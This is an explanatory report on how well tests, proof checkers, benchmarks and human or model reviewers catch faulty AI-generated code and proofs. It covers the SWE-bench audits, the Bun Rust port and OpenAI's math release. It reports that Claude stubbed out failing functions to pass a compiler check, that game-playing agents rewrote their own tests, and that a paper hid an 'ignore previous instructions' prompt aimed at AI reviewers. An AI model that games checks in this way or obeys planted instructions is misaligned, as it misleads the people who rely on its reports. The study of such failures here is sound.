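Reviewers can also make the same error because they lack the same fact. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three older models forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so surprise alone probably doesn't explain the models' higher correlation.

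In the delivery example, ten models given only the request may all use the price before discounts, because the request doesn't include the shop's rule.

The same reasoning applies when someone plants a false statement or hidden instructions in a bug report, because the report can mislead both the model that works from it and the reviewer that reads it. Not having seen the earlier conversation doesn't protect a fresh copy of the model, and a different model may also believe the false statement. A check based on a separate source, such as the shop's own tests or a separate record of its rules, avoids this problem as long as the attacker can't change that source too.

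## Audits of the tests and validators themselves

An external check can give a model information it lacked and still be wrong. Auditors have found tests that pass incorrect work, reject correct work, or measure something other than what their users want. In the last case, even an accurate result doesn't settle whether the work is good.

In the online shop, a test that calls a function by a name the developers happened to choose would reject a correct patch that uses another name. Tests that check prices also don't measure whether the developers could maintain the new code.

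Most audits examine coding benchmarks, which offer thousands of patches to recheck. The results apply more widely because many of these tests come from real projects and resemble those a pipeline would use. Several experiments on outside checks and self-written tests also used these benchmarks to decide which answers were right.

### Tests that miss errors

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct? (2023)* introduced EvalPlus, a framework that adds test inputs to an existing benchmark. A language model writes some of the inputs, and a program produces more by making small changes to existing ones. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), EvalPlus made the HumanEval benchmark 81 times larger. This lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes, by 13.6–15.3% on average. The evaluation covered 14 models, including GPT-4, according to *Large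 Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023).

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes an incorrect program that passed the original tests. The problem asks for the positive numbers in a list, but the model's program also rounded each number down to a whole number, so it would return 2 instead of 2.5. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

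Tests for real software have gaps too. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues, runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's test files on passing patches from three coding tools. On average, 7.8% of these patches failed, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points.

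Wang and colleagues then compared each patch with the developers' own by having a language model write tests that one would pass and the other would fail. These tests revealed a difference in 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't always an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. From this they estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches are wrong, and that counting them as correct raises the tools' scores by roughly six points.

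One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy rejected ordinary points because it wrongly treated their coordinates as imaginary numbers. The patch stopped the error by skipping the check in that mode. SymPy would then also accept points with imaginary coordinates, which none of the benchmark's tests for the issue caught.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched harder for such errors. They had a language model write tests for untested code near each fix. The model also wrote faulty patches that could still pass, and they added tests to catch these. The strengthened tests rejected 19.8% of the patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

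This figure may be too high. In one of Yu and colleagues' own examples, agents had to resolve an issue about how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The developers' patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches without this step passed the original test but failed a new one, in which the password isn't text. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so a reviewer could reasonably disagree about whether these patches are wrong. The model that wrote the new tests had also seen the developers' patch. Yu and colleagues added a step to loosen tests that depended too closely on that patch, but a language model decided which tests those were.

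The estimates of 11% and 19.8% come from different patches and different standards. Wang and colleagues counted a patch that behaved differently as wrong only if they were certain after inspecting it, while Yu and colleagues counted every failure on the new tests. Results also depend on how much researchers search for weaknesses in the tests. The earlier UTBoost project strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 issues, compared with 251 for Yu and colleagues.

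### Tests that reject right answers

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit from February 2026 that mainly found false rejections. OpenAI selected 138 of the 500 issues because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each issue, and another team checked any problem they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 issues had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

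In 35.5% of the audited issues, the tests required details of the developers' solution that a correct patch didn't need. For example, the tests for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue description never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses a different one fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One SymPy patch fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

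The 59.4% figure covers only issues that OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them. Broken tests cause some of those failures, so the figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 issues, or 16.4% of the 500. Even that share is higher than the 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates are flawed. The selection also makes lenient tests hard to find, because a model is more likely to pass them, and issues it usually passes are left out of the sample.

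OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew this advice after auditing the benchmark in July 2026. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the prompts, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents that could run the code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks.

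OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The 445 tasks the filter didn't flag never got the same close review, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed. This audit did cover lenient tests. The engineers chose them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

Broken tasks don't always lower a model's score. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, although OpenAI considers only about 70% of the tasks sound. Even if the best model passed every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. On others, the model may have guessed the missing requirement or remembered it from training.

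### Tests that measure something else

GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to Django introducing a parameter with this name around version 4.1. The code did pass the tests, but the result partly measures the model's memory of Django rather than its skill at fixing bugs.

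The way a test runs can also distort its results. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe early experiments on repairing the PHP interpreter, the program that runs PHP code. The tests used the interpreter itself to help determine their results, so a bad patch could affect whether it passed. A system optimised against a fixed test may also learn to pass the test without doing the task.

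Tests of behaviour don't measure other things developers care about, such as whether the code is easy to maintain. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied whether developers would accept patches that pass such tests. Its *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge into the projects.

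Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one also had an error in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average, so the patches might still have saved time.

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

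After this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower on average with the maintainers than with the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half the patches that passed the tests. Some objections were about style, but others were that the patch didn't fix the issue or broke other code.

Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, so METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use.

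The maintainers also reviewed some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them. OpenAI found far more false rejections, but it deliberately chose issues that models often failed. Maintainers may also turn down a patch that fixes the issue if its code is poor, which would hide some of the tests' false rejections.

### How many passing answers are wrong

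A team that ships whatever passes needs to know how many of the passing answers are wrong. This depends on the check's two error rates and on how many answers were right beforehand. Let r be the share of answers that are right before the check, α the false-rejection rate and β the false-pass rate. Right answers that pass make up r(1 − α) of all answers, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − r)β. The share of passing answers that are wrong is therefore

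(1 − r)β / [(1 − r)β + r(1 − α)]

Stroebl and colleagues provide figures for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on HumanEval. The original tests passed every right program (α = 0) and 25% of the wrong ones (β = 0.25). The model's programs were right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. For 1,000 programs of each kind, the formula gives:

| Task | Right programs, all of which pass | Wrong programs | Wrong programs that pass | Share of passes that are wrong |
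|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 870 | 130 | 33 | 3.6% |
| Hard | 130 | 870 | 218 | 63% |

The tests have the same error rates in both rows, but a pass is much weaker evidence on a hard task because many more of the programs are wrong to begin with. To make a pass equally reliable on the hard task, the developers would have to cut the false-pass rate from 25% to about 0.6%.

False rejections also raise the share of passing programs that are wrong, because they remove correct programs from the passing group. If the tests rejected 30% of correct programs as well, about 71% of the programs that passed on the hard task would be wrong.

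### Repeated sampling with an imperfect check

A pipeline can keep generating and testing answers until one passes. This worked well on puzzles where the checking program never accepted a wrong answer. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, though, each new attempt is another chance for one to get through.

Stroebl and colleagues model this with a mixture of 58% easy tasks and 42% hard ones. The table is based on their figures for Llama 3.1 8B and the assumption that attempts are independent. Each row covers only the tasks on which all earlier attempts failed.

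| Attempt | Right program passes | Wrong program passes | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% | 58% |

The model usually solves easy tasks on its first attempt, so the tasks left after that are mostly hard. After one failure, the chance that a task is easy drops from 58% to 17%.

With one attempt, the pipeline returns a correct program for 56% of tasks, a wrong one for 11%, and nothing for the other 33%. With unlimited attempts, it returns a correct program for 72% and a wrong one for 28%. The extra attempts therefore add slightly more wrong programs than correct ones.

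The best number of attempts depends on how harmful a wrong program is. If it does as much harm as a right program does good, the pipeline should stop after two attempts, because a third is more likely to return a wrong program than a right one. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. If it does ten times as much, the pipeline shouldn't use this model at all.

Stroebl and colleagues found similar limits when they drew 200 programs per task from real models. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. For some models, such as the Code Llama family, false passes increased more slowly with further attempts, so it was worth trying more times when errors did little harm.

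Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were also wrong more often. A weak model can't match a stronger one through repeated sampling if its passing programs are right less often than the stronger model's first attempts. Several models could never have matched GPT-4o this way. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests for those tasks might remove most of it.

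Older repair programs, which searched through many possible edits to faulty code, had a similar problem. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Long and Rinard in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Searching more edits could lead the programs to find fewer correct repairs, because they often stopped at a wrong patch that passed.

### What a proof checker certifies

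A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. Stroebl and colleagues call it an "oracle verifier" because it never accepts an incorrect proof. β is therefore zero in the formula, and every passing proof is correct, however hard the task. A checker may fail to accept a correct proof, for instance if it runs out of time, but the pipeline can then try another. Repeated sampling is therefore much safer with a proof checker than with ordinary tests.

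But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not express what its author intended. The shop's rule is that a customer can use a code once per order, but a developer might write the requirement as "no customer can use a code twice". The patch that blocks returning customers satisfies this requirement, so the checker would rightly accept a proof that it does, even though the patch violates the shop's rule.

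A statement can also leave out part of the task. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program sorts a list, but requires only that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the statement should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. In mathematics, a statement's assumptions might contradict each other, and then any conclusion follows from them.

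More sampling can't correct these errors, because every new proof is a proof of the same statement. If the model writes the statement itself, it can build in its own misreading of the task, as it can when it writes its own tests. A proof checker still saves work, because a person has to review only the statement and the definitions it uses, which are often much shorter than the proof.

A reviewer can check a statement by looking for an obviously bad solution that satisfies it, such as a program that returns an empty list.

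### How to measure a validator

The most direct way to audit a check is to run it on answers that people have already judged, then count the wrong answers it passes and the correct answers it fails. The sample needs wrong answers that failed the check as well as wrong answers that passed, because the false-pass rate is the share of all wrong answers that pass. The 19.8% that Yu and colleagues report, like the figures from Reflexion, is instead the share of passing answers that are wrong.

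The sample also has to be fairly large. If a check rejects all 60 wrong answers in a sample, its false-pass rate could still be nearly 5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The answers should come from the same model and kinds of task as the pipeline, because another model may make mistakes that are easier or harder to catch.

When few real errors are available, developers can plant some. In mutation testing, they make small changes to a correct program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and count how many altered programs fail the tests. Yu and colleagues used more realistic faults. They also looked for altered patches that still worked, which the tests should accept.

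Suppose the shop's developers write 50 faulty versions of a patch and 20 correct alternatives. If eight faulty versions pass the tests and three correct ones fail, the estimated false-pass rate is 16% and the estimated false-rejection rate is 15%. The correct alternatives should differ from the developers' solution, because real correct patches often do. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' code.

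Planted faults may not resemble the mistakes a model makes. Yu and colleagues also designed theirs to pass the original tests, so the faults can help find gaps in those tests but can't be used to estimate how many errors the tests would normally miss. Deciding which altered patches are correct can also introduce errors. Yu and colleagues decided by a vote of three language models, and such models often make the same mistakes as each other.

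Some faulty tests can be found without labelled answers. If every answer fails a test, the test is worth inspecting before blaming the model. Stroebl and colleagues found 28 problems in MBPP+, an extended set of short Python problems, where every program that passed the original tests failed the added ones. The main cause was a bug that made the answer-comparison code crash on large numbers.

Wu and colleagues recommend recording where the tests and their expected results came from, what behaviour they cover, and whether the model saw them while working. The record would also list any tests that crashed or didn't run, and any cases that reviewers couldn't settle. For added tests, they also recommend reporting how many new faults the tests catch, how many valid patches still pass, and how much the testing costs. They have not yet tested whether such records reduce the work of reviewing patches.

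## Reports and surveys from systems in use

Teams that run AI agents for real users rely more on people than on model judges or automated rules to tell whether the agents work. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 responses to an online survey. The survey's 47 questions covered why teams build agents, how they build and evaluate them, and what goes wrong. The main results are for the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or in a pilot.

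Of these systems, 74% depended on human evaluation, 52% on model judges and 42% on rule-based checks, the category closest to executable tests. Many teams combine methods. Three-quarters of teams had no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or A/B tests, which compare two versions with real users.

The design of these agents makes human review practical. About 68% take at most ten steps before a person steps in, and 93% serve people rather than other software. Most can take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for someone to review the output.

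These shares cover evaluation in general, which can include trials before release as well as checks on each output. A team may also use people simply because nobody has a test for its task. The sample isn't random. Pan and colleagues began the interviews with their professional contacts and distributed the survey through events and online networks for agent developers. They advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They collected the data between April and November 2025, so newer models may have changed the shares.

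*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a later study of practitioners, found a similar pattern. Participants wanted automated evaluation but still relied heavily on developers' intuition, user feedback and expert assessments.

### What people and model judges miss

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares a person, a model judge and the two together on data from agents in use. Each judged whether an agent had completed its task and was scored against independently reviewed human labels. For one agent, the smallest sample that fits the published percentages has 78 cases, with the task completed in 26 of them. The counts below are calculated from those two numbers.

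| Reviewer | Accuracy | False passes | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 75.6% | 7 of 52 (13%) | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Person | 67.9% | 18 of 52 (35%) | 7 of 26 (27%) |
| Both together | 82.1% | 8 of 52 (15%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |

The person accepted far more failed tasks than the model did, while the model rejected nearly half of the completed ones. Together they made 14 errors, compared with 19 for the model alone and 25 for the person alone. This fits the experiments in which two different models found more planted errors than two copies of one model.

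The agreement is loose, though. The combined workflow used two reviewers per case instead of one, and a difference of five errors in 78 cases could be due to chance. The paper includes no confidence intervals and doesn't claim the combination is statistically better.

### Human review under load

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) examines pull requests, or proposed code changes, at a company that had set its developers a "2x" mandate. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

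The number of pull requests per developer also grew, by a factor of 1.8 at the level of AI use in April 2026. As a rough calculation, for every 100 pull requests before the change, 89 had a human review. Afterwards there would be 180, of which about 122 had one. The number without human review would therefore grow fivefold, from 11 to about 58. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster.

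The merge rate stayed almost flat. After adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change, He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests merged at the same rate as others. Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8, while reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose by a factor of 1.4 per developer. Reverts therefore became about 22% rarer relative to all pull requests.

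These figures are weak evidence that model reviewers can replace people without harm. A merge rate measures how many changes get past the reviewers, and here the reviewers had changed, as He and colleagues point out. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. Neither figure would record code that works but that maintainers would reject, as happened in METR's study. The company also changed its output targets, its use of AI and its review process over the same period, and there was no similar company for comparison.

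After the mandate, AI-written changes that people reviewed received about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined human review of pull requests in open-source projects for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it.

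*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review, whoever wrote it. It calculated a rate for each project before combining them, so that the largest projects didn't dominate the result.

Projects that skip reviews seem to choose which changes to review based on risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that these projects merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes. For human developers, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Treating tests as low-risk is questionable, given what happened to the game-playing agents that rewrote their own tests.

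Model reviewers can also be manipulated by the work they review. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a scientific paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in one of its figures, in tiny text that matched the colour of the graph. The instruction was to ignore previous instructions and give the paper a good review. Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, found the text in a preprint, and the publisher later retracted the paper.

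### Moving Bun to another language

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large project that combined tests, a compiler and model reviewers. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and its own code was 535,496 lines of the language Zig. In May 2026, Sumner used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it into Rust in 11 days. The translation added more than a million lines, too many for him to read in full. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

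#### The checks before release

Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript and doesn't depend on the language of the program it tests, so the old tests could check the new code. On one Linux system, the suite ran 60,624 tests, which compared results with expected values 1,386,826 times. Because the suite already existed, it did not have the main weakness of self-written tests.

Rust's compiler provided another outside check. In ordinary Rust code, it rejects many memory errors that Zig lets through, such as using memory after releasing it. At one stage it reported about 16,000 errors, and Sumner had up to 64 copies of Claude working through them.

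A model can also pass a compiler check without doing the task. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with stubs, which compile but don't do the work. It also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that the problem stopped within a few hours.

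The reviewers were other copies of Claude, at least two for each copy that wrote code. They worked in separate conversations, and their only job was to find reasons the code would fail. In Sumner's examples, the reviewer saw only the code change. In a trial on three files, reviewers also checked that the new code behaved like the Zig original.

One error they caught involved a pipe, a channel for passing data between programs. The new code called a library to close the pipe, then freed the pipe's memory immediately. Because the library closes the pipe slightly later, it would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code had compiled without errors.

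The number of failing test files dropped from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first run on Bun's shared test machines. On 14 May, the whole suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running before he merged the code.

Some failures during the port came from the tests rather than the ported code. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and checked that it returned an error message instead of crashing. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the whole file successfully, so it failed the test. Auditors found similar false rejections in coding benchmarks.

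#### The faults that surfaced later

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the port and then broke. His team has fixed them all. He explains four:

| What the port got wrong | What happened |
|---|---|
| Rust removes everything inside a debug-only assertion from the released program, and one assertion contained a step that did real work | Live page updates broke in some React projects |
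| A Rust function stops the program on an odd number of bytes, where Bun's Zig code ignored the last one | Reading some files as text crashed Bun |
| A placeholder of 64 stayed in the code where the original had 2,048 | Large projects reached a limit of 270,272 stored filenames, down from 8.4 million |
| The new code processed colour markers after inserting a package name instead of before | A stray "r" appeared after the name |

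An ideal reader of both versions of the code would have seen each of these faults, so they are part of the excess risk, and another reading could have removed them. A comment even marked the placeholder as temporary. The test suite also missed the faults. The first appeared only in the released version, so no test of the debug version could have caught it.

Older bugs had also reached users despite the test suite. According to Sumner, the next version of Bun fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig version. After merging the port, his team fuzzed all of Bun's parsers, feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes, and people review each one.

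Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version of Bun since June 2026. Sumner says that it starts faster but that hardly anyone noticed any other change. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code. This supports the claim that Anthropic shipped the port, but it is not evidence of the port's quality.

The project's results are consistent with experiments in which a model repairs its work against a standard it didn't write. But translation is an unusually favourable task, because a working program already existed for every file. A new feature has no such original and may not have tests yet. Sumner also changed many things at once, including the model, the language, the compiler's checks and the reviewers, and he watched the process himself for most of the 11 days. No run left out the tests or the reviewers, so nobody can say how many faults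 each prevented.

#### Advice from the developers

Sumner's article also gives engineering advice, though it is a developer's own account and comes from a company that sells the model. He considers compiler errors better feedback than a style guide, because a style guide works only if reviewers enforce it. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. When the same kind of error kept appearing, he changed the instructions that produced the code instead of fixing each case by hand.

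He also used software limits where instructions were not enough. Some tests create thousands of processes or write gigabytes to disk, so he ran them under limits on memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Sumner recommends separating the writer from the reviewer because he thinks the copy of Claude that wrote the code wants it accepted. Song's experiment with planted errors only partly supports this, because a fresh session had no clear advantage over a single ordinary review. The Bun reviewers also differed from Song's in number, instructions and the code they read, so their success doesn't show how much a fresh conversation helped.

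### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If each family has one main result, about 156 main results had a machine-checked proof and about 216 did not.

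OpenAI warned that the remaining results were at different stages of verification and that some of those without Lean proofs might contain errors, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It also described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

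Errors appeared within a day, and on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in a calculation. The mistake invalidated a central argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

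According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs. This is unsurprising, since Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign. Press reports don't make clear how many of the 14 revised manuscripts had Lean proofs.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts, 2.4% of the release, include only those with issues that somebody found in the first day. Some of the revisions were minor, such as an update to an old citation, so the percentage isn't an estimate of the release's error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

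OpenAI was more cautious in an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which it said it had helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first this time as well.

Publishing everything together left much of the checking to mathematicians. OpenAI's guide to the collection alone is about 40 pages long, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called even the list of summaries overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. A model had produced work faster than people could review it, as had also happened at the company that He and colleagues studied.

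The release can't show how much the Lean proofs improved the results. OpenAI chose which results to formalise, and easier or more important ones may have been more likely to get a Lean proof. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland has asked the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. A full record of the attempts, including any wrong proofs OpenAI discarded, would let mathematicians estimate how often the model presents a wrong proof as correct.
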